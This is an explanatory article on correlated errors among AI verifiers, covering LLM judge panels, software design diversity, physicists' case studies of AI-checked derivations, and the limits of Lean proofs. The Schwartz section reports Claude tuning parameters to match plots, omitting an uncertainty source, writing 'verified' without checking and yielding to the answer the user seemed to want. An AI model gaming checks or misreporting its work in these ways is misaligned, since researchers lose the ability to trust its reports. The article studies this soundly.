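Correlated errors limit this benefit, and statisticians measure the loss with an effective number of votes. The average of n independent votes, each with variance V, has variance V/n. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance is V(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. This is as noisy as the average of

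n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.25 even a thousand votes are worth less than four. The correlation in this formula is between judges' errors over all the items they judge, whereas ρ in the model of repeated checks concerns only wrong derivations, so the two values are not interchangeable.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, every model decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The most common label among 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more models of the same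 kind could never raise this above about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying the best member requires the answer key. Changing the prompt or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

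All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%. Their unanimous verdicts were about as reliable as agreement between two independent judges of average accuracy, who would be wrong on about 10% of the items they agreed on if their errors fell equally on the two wrong labels.

Some of these errors may be disputes about the labels, because the humans often disagreed. But these disputes probably aren't the main reason for the correlation, since the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the humans chose the same label. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the effective number was 1.99.

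Other panels have done slightly better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. A panel can therefore help even when most of its votes are redundant. None of these panels checked long derivations, where the judges' errors could be more or less correlated.

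The formula also applies when one verifier judges many answers to the same problem. Some training methods compare each answer's score with its group's average, assuming that the verifier's mistakes average out. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, all generated by a small Qwen model. The verifiers were simple programs that compare a final answer with the answer key. Their errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so averaging over eight answers reduced the error only as much as averaging over 1.7 answers with independent errors would.

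The correlation was strong for fractions and symbolic expressions, which such programs can misread in the same way every time, and close to zero for answers with units. Xin notes that part of the correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others. The measured effect on training was small. Switching between four such programs moved an answer from one side of its group's average to the other in at most 0.83% of groups. That comparison can't reveal errors that all four programs share.

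### The same problem in software

Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. To protect critical systems against programming mistakes, they had several teams write the same program separately, ran all the versions and took the majority output. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used separately written software on its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

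The method's predicted reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at two American universities wrote the versions from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984 the experimenters ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already run on several million test cases in an earlier experiment at another institute.

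Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, while the statistics in the paper imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The specification caused neither mistake. Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may also be more likely to survive debugging and testing, which would be the same selection effect as in repeated checks.

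Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain that separately written programs can fail together because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Let θ be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on a given input. Two versions picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over inputs, this is the square of the mean of θ plus its variance, as with q above, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

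When programs are reliable, shared errors can make them fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that half of all versions fail on one input in every hundred, and none fail on the rest. A version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. In fact, two randomly chosen versions both fail on 0.25% of inputs on average, which is a hundred times as many.

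Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for the other. A covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods, then replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two different methods can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

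Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to finding faults, which is closer to checking derivations. Their data came from an experiment in which students looked for 16 planted faults in two railway-signalling programs, either by reading the code or by running tests. On average, a single reader missed 42.6% of the faults and a single tester missed 48.3%. Two readers would both miss 24.4% of them, and two testers 30.6%. A reader and a tester would both miss 18.9%, slightly less than the 20.6% expected if their misses were independent. Adding a tester to a reader therefore helped more than adding a second reader, even though testers missed more faults on their own.

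### Measuring the correlation

These student figures imply a ρ of about 0.26 between two readers and 0.29 between two testers, so the value of 0.3 in Han's example is plausible. Song's experiment, in which models reviewed texts with planted errors, implies a ρ of about 0.31 between a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review.

To measure ρ for a particular generator and verifier, one collects wrong derivations that the generator really produced and runs the verifier on each of them twice. Suppose it passes 300 of 1,000 on each run, and 153 on both. With independent verdicts, about 90 would have passed both, and

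ρ = (0.153 − 0.3²)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3.

Han knew of no such measurement on a real generator and verifier. The method also needs someone to identify the wrong derivations without relying on the verifier, since errors that nobody else notices never enter the sample.

Planted errors have known positions, but measuring with them instead of the generator's own errors may give the wrong values. If all the planted errors resembled the obvious kind in the earlier example, which passes 5% of the time, the measurement would give a = 0.05 and ρ = 0. A derivation accepted twice would then appear 99.8% likely to be correct. With the generator's real mix of obvious and subtle errors, the figure is about 87%. Tsui's comparison of planted and natural errors suggests that such a gap is realistic.

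A low ρ is not reassuring on its own. If every error has a 95% chance of passing each check, ρ is zero because the errors don't differ in their chance of passing, but about 90% of them still pass two checks. Han's advice to keep adding checks when ρ is small therefore makes sense only if a is also well below 1.

The ceiling on reliability is much harder to measure than ρ. In one of Han's simulations, a tenth of the errors passed every check, and in another, that tenth passed each check 97% of the time. With unlimited checking, reliability would reach 91% in the first case and 100% in the second. But the results looked nearly the same with five verdicts per error, and it took 50 to tell them apart. The difference matters little for a short series of checks, since an error that passes each check 97% of the time still has a 74% chance of surviving ten.

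## What happened when physicists examined derivations that AI models had checked?

In two well-documented cases, physicists found serious errors in derivations that several AI models had already checked. One error appeared in a 2025 journal paper by Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University, which proposed a test that turned out to detect something other than what he intended. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard found the other before publishing, a wrong formula that the rest of a long calculation depended on.

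### A test for theories that conflict with relativity

In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state of a system changes over time. The standard theory is linear, meaning that the Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state. In 1989 Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear theories, in which the Hamiltonian does depend on the state. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that these theories allow faster-than-light signals, which conflicts with relativity. Physicists have kept looking for versions that avoid this problem, such as a model by Kaplan and Rajendran.

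In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) looked for a condition that nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics must meet to be compatible with relativity. The main idea came from GPT-5. Hsu writes in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he asked the model about his 2014 paper on the subject, and it proposed using Tomonaga and Schwinger's formulation of quantum field theory.

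Relativity has no universal "now". One can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and physical predictions must not depend on the choice. Picture one such moment as a surface, and push it slightly into the future at a point x and also at a distant point y. If light can't travel between the two points, observers may disagree about which push came first, so both orders must lead to the same state. Let H(x) be the ordinary Hamiltonian at x and N(x) the state-dependent addition. The test is whether

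[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(D₁ − D₂) = 0

for every allowed state. The square brackets stand for the difference between applying two operators in one order and in the other. D₁ is the change in N(x) when the push at y alters the state, and D₂ is the change in N(y) when the push at x does. In a linear theory both are zero.

Hsu applied the test to three models. In Weinberg's, N(x) depends on an expectation value (the average result of many measurements) at x. In the second, it depends on expectation values at other places at the same time. In the Kaplan–Rajendran model, it depends on expectation values at earlier points from which light could have reached x. The last two models fail the test. Weinberg's passes if operators commute (their order makes no difference) whenever they are at points that light can't connect. Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution destroys this property over time,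 and that Weinberg's model therefore fails too.

Hsu used separate model instances to write and to check the steps. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, the models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, with DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 added for the final rounds of checking, so models from five companies took part. Physics Letters B accepted the paper after peer review. A referee seems to have prompted the Kaplan–Rajendran example, which is described as "referee-driven" in the outline of the Manifold podcast episode *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*. The referees may not have known where the main idea came from, because the paper's acknowledgements mention AI mainly for checking results, formatting and exploring related work.

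### Nonlinear or non-local?

*Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) compares Hsu's three models with three state-independent Hamiltonians of similar structure. The table shows how the test classifies all six.

| What the Hamiltonian at a point involves | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Only that point | passes | passes |
| Other points at the same time | fails | fails |
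| Earlier points that light could have come from | fails | fails |

A theory passes the test if it is local, meaning that the Hamiltonian at each point involves only that point. Making the theory nonlinear never changes the result. Oppenheim accepts that non-local theories fail, since he agrees that non-local changes to the Hamiltonian conflict with relativity. But he objects that Weinberg's local model passes, even though Gisin and Polchinski had already shown that it allows signals faster than light.

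An example with two particles shows what the test leaves out. Alice and Bob are far apart, and each holds one particle of an entangled pair whose spins are always opposite when measured. Bob's Hamiltonian contains the term λ⟨Z⟩Z, where Z is +1 for spin up and −1 for spin down, ⟨Z⟩ is its expectation value and λ is a constant. Before anyone measures, ⟨Z⟩ is zero and the term vanishes. If Alice finds her spin up, Bob's ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1 and the term instantly becomes nonzero.

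Bob couldn't notice this particular change, because the term has no visible effect on a spin that points straight down. But suppose Alice measures along an axis tilted 45° from the vertical. Bob's spin then points one way or the other along that axis, and the term rotates it about the vertical, clockwise for one outcome and anticlockwise for the other. After a quarter turn, both outcomes give Bob's spin the same sideways component, 0.71 of the maximum. If Alice doesn't measure, the average sideways component is zero. With enough pairs, Bob can therefore tell whether Alice measured, even if light from her hasn't had time to reach him.

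The test can't detect this because it compares only small steps forward in time and never includes a measurement. (Oppenheim's formula for the effect appears to contain a slip of its own. It has the coefficient λ/2, while a direct calculation gives −λ/√2. Claude Opus 4.5 had polished his manuscript and simulated a round of peer review. His argument needs only a coefficient that isn't zero.)

### What the AI reviewers noticed

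Oppenheim reports that when he asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper, all three missed the flaw until he explicitly prompted them. According to his earlier post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Gemini praised the paper as a breakthrough, then reversed its assessment when he mentioned the older work. GPT-5.1 recognised that the paper added nothing new but missed the problem with the test.

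The models' agreement after a hint is weak evidence that they understood the flaw, because a model that simply defers to the latest criticism would also agree, whether or not the criticism was right. Oppenheim describes the same pattern with a different paper, on gravity and entanglement. A model typically praised the paper and couldn't find its mistakes even when he said there were at least two, but agreed that it was fatally flawed once it had his group's critique.

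Human experts missed the flaw too. In the original version of his post, Oppenheim accepted the mathematics and complained only that the question was old. He added the more serious objection in an update on December 7, 2025. Woit (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, remarks that it takes an expert in the field some effort to find the flaw. In the comments on that post, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder writes that papers on the foundations of quantum mechanics often confuse non-locality with nonlinearity. If so, models may have learned the confusion from human papers, but this is speculation.

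No one seems to have published a repeat of Oppenheim's test with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether newer models find the flaw without a hint. A repeat would now be hard to interpret, since a newer model may have been trained on the critiques or may find them in a search. The original result is also anecdotal, because Oppenheim doesn't report his prompts or how often he ran each model.

### Disagreement about the error

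Diósi (2026) argues in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* that Weinberg's local model should pass the test, because its equation gives the same result for every way of slicing spacetime. He instead places the mistake in Hsu's further argument that operators at distant points stop commuting. For any given state, the evolution is an ordinary unitary operator U. It turns operators A and B into UAU† and UBU†, where U† undoes U, and these commute whenever A and B do.

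Hsu had supported his argument with an older result in which nonlinear evolution instantly entangles distant systems. Diósi replies that the nonlinearity in that result was non-local, and that local nonlinearity creates no entanglement. Faster-than-light signals arise only if the systems are already entangled and a measurement on one collapses the state of both, and that collapse is not part of the equation under test.

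Oppenheim and Diósi agree that Weinberg's model passes the test and that Hsu's argument for rejecting it anyway doesn't work. They disagree about whether a theory that allows faster-than-light signals can still be compatible with relativity in the sense used by the test. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (Fedida and Kent, 2026) gives a reason to treat the measurement rule separately. In Fedida and Kent's nonlinear theory, a measurement changes the state only where light from it could have arrived, and they show that this prevents faster-than-light signals. Under such a rule, Bob's term would stay off until light from Alice's measurement could have reached him.

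The two diagnoses would call for different checks. A verifier that checked the paper line by line could in principle have caught the step that Diósi rejects. To raise Oppenheim's objection, it would have needed to check whether the test answers the question in the paper's title, for example by applying the test to a theory for which the answer is already known.

In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri defends part of the work. He calls GPT-5's idea neat, although he notes that Hsu had given the model a strong hint about where to look. He also points out that the linear theories in the table fail because their operators don't commute, while the nonlinear ones fail because of D₁ and D₂, which are zero unless the Hamiltonian depends on the state. The test is therefore partly sensitive to nonlinearity. It could help rule out models whose non-locality is hidden in their state-dependence, such as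 the Kaplan–Rajendran model, and Kajuri considers this potentially the most important result.

That result is also disputed. Oppenheim argues that the work of Gisin and Polchinski already rules out the Kaplan–Rajendran model. Hsu replied under Oppenheim's post that Kaplan and Rajendran believe their model escapes that argument. He suggested that because the model fails his own test, the new conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks.

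Kajuri's most serious objection is that the equation the test starts from may not be well defined. Torre and Varadarajan showed that, in more than two spacetime dimensions, evolution between arbitrary slices generally has no unitary description in the usual space of states, even for a field without interactions. GPT-5 didn't make this connection, although the result has more than 100 citations. Hsu answered that the result concerns evolution between distant slices, while his test needs only small pushes. Kajuri then asked Varadarajan, who said that even the small pushes are ill-defined. Hsu suggested that the problem may disappear in a theory with finitely many degrees of freedom, which Kajuri found plausible, but they didn't settle the matter.

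### A supervised calculation

Schwartz supervised his calculation much more closely. In *Vibe physics*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, Schwartz (2026) describes how he directed Claude Opus 4.5 with text prompts alone. He chose a problem suitable for a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself. The problem involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. The task was to correct the prediction at the Sudakov shoulder, a point in the C-parameter's distribution where the standard approximations break down.

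After three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft whose plots showed theory agreeing with simulation. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. In a later plot with uncertainty bands, Claude left out one source of uncertainty because its effect seemed too large, and altered the curve to make it smoother. Agreement with a simulation is normally good evidence for a calculation, but not if someone has adjusted the calculation to match.

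The worst error was in the factorization formula, which splits a prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately, such as one for narrow jets of particles and another for low-energy radiation. Claude had carried something over from a different physical system without adapting it. All the later results followed from this formula, so correct algebra could not remove the error. The rolling sphere derivation had the same problem because it used the constant for a hollow ball.

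Claude checked its work repeatedly and eventually found no further mistakes when Schwartz asked it to look, but it had missed an error that he later identified. Schwartz didn't notice the error immediately either, and then needed hours to confirm it. Fixing it was much easier. He told Claude that the part of the formula for particles travelling close together was wrong, and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results that depended on it.

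Claude also didn't come up with the standard checks itself, so Schwartz had to name them. One was renormalization group invariance, which requires that the physical prediction not depend on the arbitrary energy scale introduced in the calculation. Another was to expand the new result in powers of the interaction strength and compare it with simpler calculations that keep only a fixed number of terms. Each check revealed bugs and took Claude only about five minutes.

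Some of the checks Claude reported were worthless. When Schwartz asked it to verify that its formulas expanded correctly, it wrote documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. He also found that it sometimes wrote "verified" without having checked anything, and that it tended to stop after finding one error. He therefore kept asking until it found nothing new. But he noticed that under pressure Claude would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, so an error it reports only after repeated requests needs checking too.

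Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check detailed write-ups of Claude's calculations, and he reports that GPT and Claude caught each other's errors. For one component of the prediction, Claude had asserted in its draft how low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter, without deriving it. When Claude worked out the relationship from scratch, it was quadratic instead of linear. GPT eventually solved the required integral, and Claude used the solution.

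Schwartz took agreement among all three models as a good sign, but he found a few places where all three had missed terms. None of the models seemed to apply MS-bar subtraction correctly, a convention for removing infinities from a calculation together with certain constants. They couldn't handle a leftover log(4π) correctly. These may be shared blind spots, although three models can also miss a difficult term for unrelated reasons. Schwartz doesn't say how many such places there were, or how many errors the models caught.

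He still considers the method a great success. The project took two weeks and 50 to 60 hours of his time, and he estimates it would have taken three to five months without AI. Anthropic makes Claude and published the post, so his praise warrants more caution than his list of errors.

### How errors change as models improve

Schwartz found that Claude kept returning to textbook conventions, even after he had made it write down the ones he wanted. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports similar errors in a broader test of 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, from advanced graduate to early research level. Twelve models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75.

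The physicists sorted the wrong answers into four kinds. In a conceptual error, the model uses the wrong physics or method. In a calculation error, it uses the right approach but makes a mistake carrying it out. In a "strong-prior" error, it follows a familiar textbook result instead of the problem's instructions or its own derivation. In an instruction-following error, it doesn't give the requested answer in the requested form.

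The table compares the better-scoring half of the models with the rest. The last two columns are estimates that combine these shares with the models' scores.

| Kind of error | Share of errors, better half | Share of errors, other models | Errors per model, better half | Errors per model, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% | 0.9 | 11.5 |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% | 0.8 | 4.5 |
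| Strong-prior | 23.4% | 13.4% | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Instruction-following | 31.5% | 20.8% | 1.2 | 5.1 |

Better models make fewer errors of every kind, but conceptual errors fall fastest, so strong-prior errors make up a larger share of those that remain. The strong-prior share rises from 17% to 34% with better models, and the calculation share from 23% to 32%. These figures exclude instruction-following errors, many of which concern only the form of the answer.

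Kimi K3 made one of the strong-prior errors. The problem asked for a conserved charge and specified the transformation that defines the charge and fixes its scale. The model derived the correct expression, but then made it wrong by multiplying it by the coupling constant e so that the first term would match the conventional electric charge.

The boundaries between the kinds of error aren't sharp. The published example of a conceptual error is a miscount by GPT-5.6 Luna that could equally be classed as a slip. In a diagram of interacting particles, each internal line uses up two line ends, but the model counted only one. In the example of a calculation error, GPT-5.6 Terra overlooked how the problem had scaled a field, and so got twice the correct value for the square of the Higgs mass. Claude Opus 5 assigned the categories. Liu and colleagues compared its judgements of correctness with those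 of human experts, but they don't report such a comparison for the kinds of error.

Strong-prior errors could be particularly hard for another model to catch. The wrong result is often correct for a similar problem, so a verifier trained on the same textbooks may accept it because it matches a result in them. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether different models substitute the same textbook result in the same problem, so the measured correlations between models remain the more direct evidence of shared errors.

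A model that relies on familiar results can also give a right answer after a bad derivation. Claude Opus 5 judged that, on average, 7.2% of the models' correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them. It agreed with human experts on this in 73% of a sample of responses. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to derive the central charge of a theory, a number that helps characterise it. The expression in its working simplifies to 2 for every value of a parameter λ. The model nevertheless gave the correct formula, which does depend on λ, and mentioned sign tracking "which many references confirm". A benchmark that checks only final answers would count this as a success, but the same shortcut would produce a wrong answer in a problem where the familiar formula doesn't apply.

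### How often does this happen?

The cases of Hsu and Schwartz show that an important error can survive checks by several models from different companies. They don't show how often this happens, because they weren't chosen at random. Hsu's paper attracted critics because he had announced it as a first and OpenAI executives had promoted it. Schwartz had planned from the start to study how well Claude could do the work. If the two cases had been a random sample of AI-checked derivations, finding a missed error in both would have implied, with 95% confidence, that at least 22% of such derivations contain one.

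This selection could bias our impression of how common errors are in either direction. Nobody has a reason to write a critique of a correct AI-checked derivation, so the published cases may make errors look too common. But an error in a paper that no expert reads closely remains unknown, which makes errors look too rare.

Both cases also involve models from 2025, and some of the errors have probably become less common since then. GPT-5.2, which Schwartz used for planning, scored 78.7% on the quantum field theory problems, while GPT-6.1 Sol, released nine months later, scored 100%. But each problem has a clearly defined question and a known answer, and Liu and colleagues had revised the wording to remove ambiguities. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a newer model would notice that a test like Hsu's answers the wrong question.

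## Does a machine-checked proof remove the problem in mathematics?

A machine-checked proof removes the problem for the steps of an argument. The program that checks them isn't trained on text, so it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. The problem remains for the specification, meaning the formal statement and definitions that the proof is about. If one model translates a mathematical claim into a specification and another checks the translation, both can misread the claim in the same way.

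### How a proof assistant works

Lean, the proof assistant in most of the cases below, treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, called a proof term. A proof of "p and q" is a pair that contains a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. For example, this theorem states that "p and q" implies "q and p":

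```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line contains the statement, and the second contains the proof term, a function that takes a pair h and returns its two parts in the opposite order. Lean's kernel works out the type of this term and compares it with the statement. Since h.2 proves q and h.1 proves p, the function returns a proof of "q and p". If the generator had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the kernel would have rejected it because it proves "p and q".

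For longer proofs, people and models mostly write commands called tactics, and Lean runs programs that build the term. The kernel checks only the finished term, however ingenious or buggy those programs are. Because the kernel doesn't have to search for a proof, a simple program can certify the work of a far stronger generator. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) therefore recommends using a language model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" for a checker that contains no AI.

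### What acceptance guarantees

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof term, the statement follows from the axioms in Lean's logic, with every name in the statement read according to its formal definition. To conclude that the mathematical claim is true, a reader still has to trust the kernel and the axioms, and trust that the formal statement and its definitions express the claim.

A Lean proof can use a few standard axioms and any that its author has added. Someone who adds the desired theorem as an axiom can prove it in one line. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals both, although DeMillo and Lipton cite attacks that got false axioms past Lean's auditing commands.

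The kernel can have bugs. The Lean (2026) release notes of July 22 describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's (2026) notes of July 28 describe a more serious one that Ramana Kumar found. Either bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. The second bug worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

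Kumar's bug led to a formal "refutation" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Lean's kernel accepted the false proof, and so did nanoda, a separately written kernel. Checking a proof with independent kernels is a standard safeguard. In a June presentation, Lean's developers (2026) had argued that disagreement between such kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, but the safeguard failed here because both kernels accepted the proof.

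DeMillo and Lipton attribute the double failure to "shared architectural blind spots". The developers' account, quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, instead describes two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. A proof written in good faith would almost never trigger two unrelated bugs at once. But anyone searching for any input that both kernels accept may find one that triggers both bugs, and training a model to get its proofs accepted rewards finding such inputs.

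Kumar's bug was also hard to trigger by accident, because it required code that passes a definition directly to the kernel. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the fault. The developers have since fixed both bugs, and users can recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel. For proofs that nobody designed to deceive, mistakes in the specification are probably a bigger risk than kernel bugs.

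### Provable, but not what anyone meant

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. No one had proved it when the following Lean theorem would already have passed:

```
theorem goldbach :
    (∀ n : ℕ, Even n ∧ 2 < n) →
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 1).2 (by decide)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists". A correct translation would read "for every n, if n is even and greater than 2, then n is the sum of two primes". In this version the brackets close too early, so the statement reads "if every n is even and greater than 2, then every n is the sum of two primes". The hypothesis is false, because 1 is neither even nor greater than 2. The last line applies the hypothesis to 1, obtains 2 < 1, and uses the rule that anything follows from a falsehood.

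The theorem is true and its proof is valid. Its conclusion is false, since 1 is not the sum of two primes, but a theorem with an impossible hypothesis is true whatever its conclusion. The name "goldbach" is only a label, and Lean doesn't check that it fits the theorem.

Definitions can hide the same kind of fault. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a hypothetical textbook that defines n as the smallest whole number for which some equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Suppose the equation is x + y = n, where x and y are whole numbers. It always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no such smallest n, and r is undefined. But the "smallest element" function in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, returns 0 for an empty set. A translation that uses this function sets n = 0 and r = 1 without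 warning, and the kernel accepts the theorem even though r is undefined in the textbook.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every definition of this type, whether the number exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. This rules out a translator that is right about every conceivable text, but leaves open how well one can do on typical texts. A translator can also write "assuming that such an n exists" into the formal statement, where a reader can see the assumption.

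### Who judges the translation?

One could check a specification mechanically by comparing it with another formal version of the same claim, but then someone has to establish that the second version is faithful. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calls this the "grounding regress" and argues that it can end only in an unaided human judgement that a formal object means an informal one. In practice a language model can make that judgement too, but its judgement then has the same problems with correlated errors as any other language model's reading of a text.

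Fermat's Last Theorem shows how two models could share a misreading. A textbook might state that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. "Any" here means "even a single one", but elsewhere in mathematics it usually means "every". A model that reads it that way would formalize the claim that no a, b and c satisfy the equation for every n greater than 2 at once. This has a one-line proof. If a³ + b³ = c³, then c is larger than a and b, so

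c⁴ = ca³ + cb³ > a⁴ + b⁴,

and the equation fails for n = 4. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Anthropic's recent formal proof of the real theorem took 13 million lines.

A model is unlikely to misread such a famous theorem, because the correct version appears many times in its training data. That doesn't help with a new conjecture. If the second model also reads "any" as "every", it approves the translation, and the kernel then certifies the easy theorem. A search for impossible hypotheses would not catch the error, because the statement has none.

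The Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement by mathematicians about AI, warns that AI can produce unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. It says this also applies to formalizations, where "the difficulty lies in the translation between computer-encoded and human presentations ...".

A project by Meta is the clearest example of models approving bad translations. In the spring of 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Lean's kernel accepted all of the code, but other AI systems did most of the checking of whether the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read parts of the result. In one book, where Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the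 system appeared to have proved exactly the parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib. These comments come from an online discussion and cover only two of the 26 books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project.

A textbook is especially hard to formalize faithfully, because every definition and theorem in the formal version has to mean what the book means. For a single theorem, a reader needs to trust only the final statement and the definitions it uses. If an intermediate lemma is too weak, the kernel usually rejects the proof that relies on it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes such a case. The team formalized part of a result about questioning provers who share quantum entanglement, and had to repair some of the intermediate statements before the proof could go through.

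The text that a human has to judge can therefore be far shorter than the proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to millions of lines, but stating the theorem takes only one or two. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, the maintainers carefully review each new problem before adding it, and a program checks the submitted solutions.

### When the formal proof and the paper differ

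Even with a perfect specification, a formal proof may not support the written argument that accompanies it. Bastounis and colleagues published a study of this problem in October 2026. They picked their examples instead of drawing a sample, and they report no error rate. Two of the examples are short exercises, and two come from OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

In the first exercise, a user gave GPT-6 Astra an argument that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and asked the model to write it in Lean. The claim is true, but the user's argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the "translation" had passed might conclude that the original proof was right.

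The second exercise was to show that for a symmetric matrix A, the diagonal entries of A² have a non-negative sum. The user's proof and the Lean version were both correct but used different arguments. The user's proof first changed coordinates to make A diagonal, while the Lean version directly wrote the sum as a sum of squares.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, is a much more important case. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether solutions to these equations in three dimensions always stay smooth. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a solution can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the proof came from an internal model the company called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Mint's *Why are mathematicians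 concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to solve the problem, and that formalization and verification took another 17.

OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalization of the results in its paper, but Bastounis and colleagues found two passages where the code and the paper differ:

- Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of a given function F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorems use m + 5, so they prove something weaker.
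- A later inequality limits an effect of the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the flow, while the Lean bound also depends on a second. The two bounds are hard to compare, and the Lean proof reaches its bound by a substantially different argument.

When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it reported the same mismatches after about three minutes. They had told it which passage worried them, so this doesn't show that it would have found the mismatches in an open-ended review. They think further mismatches are likely, particularly in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which they have not examined in detail.

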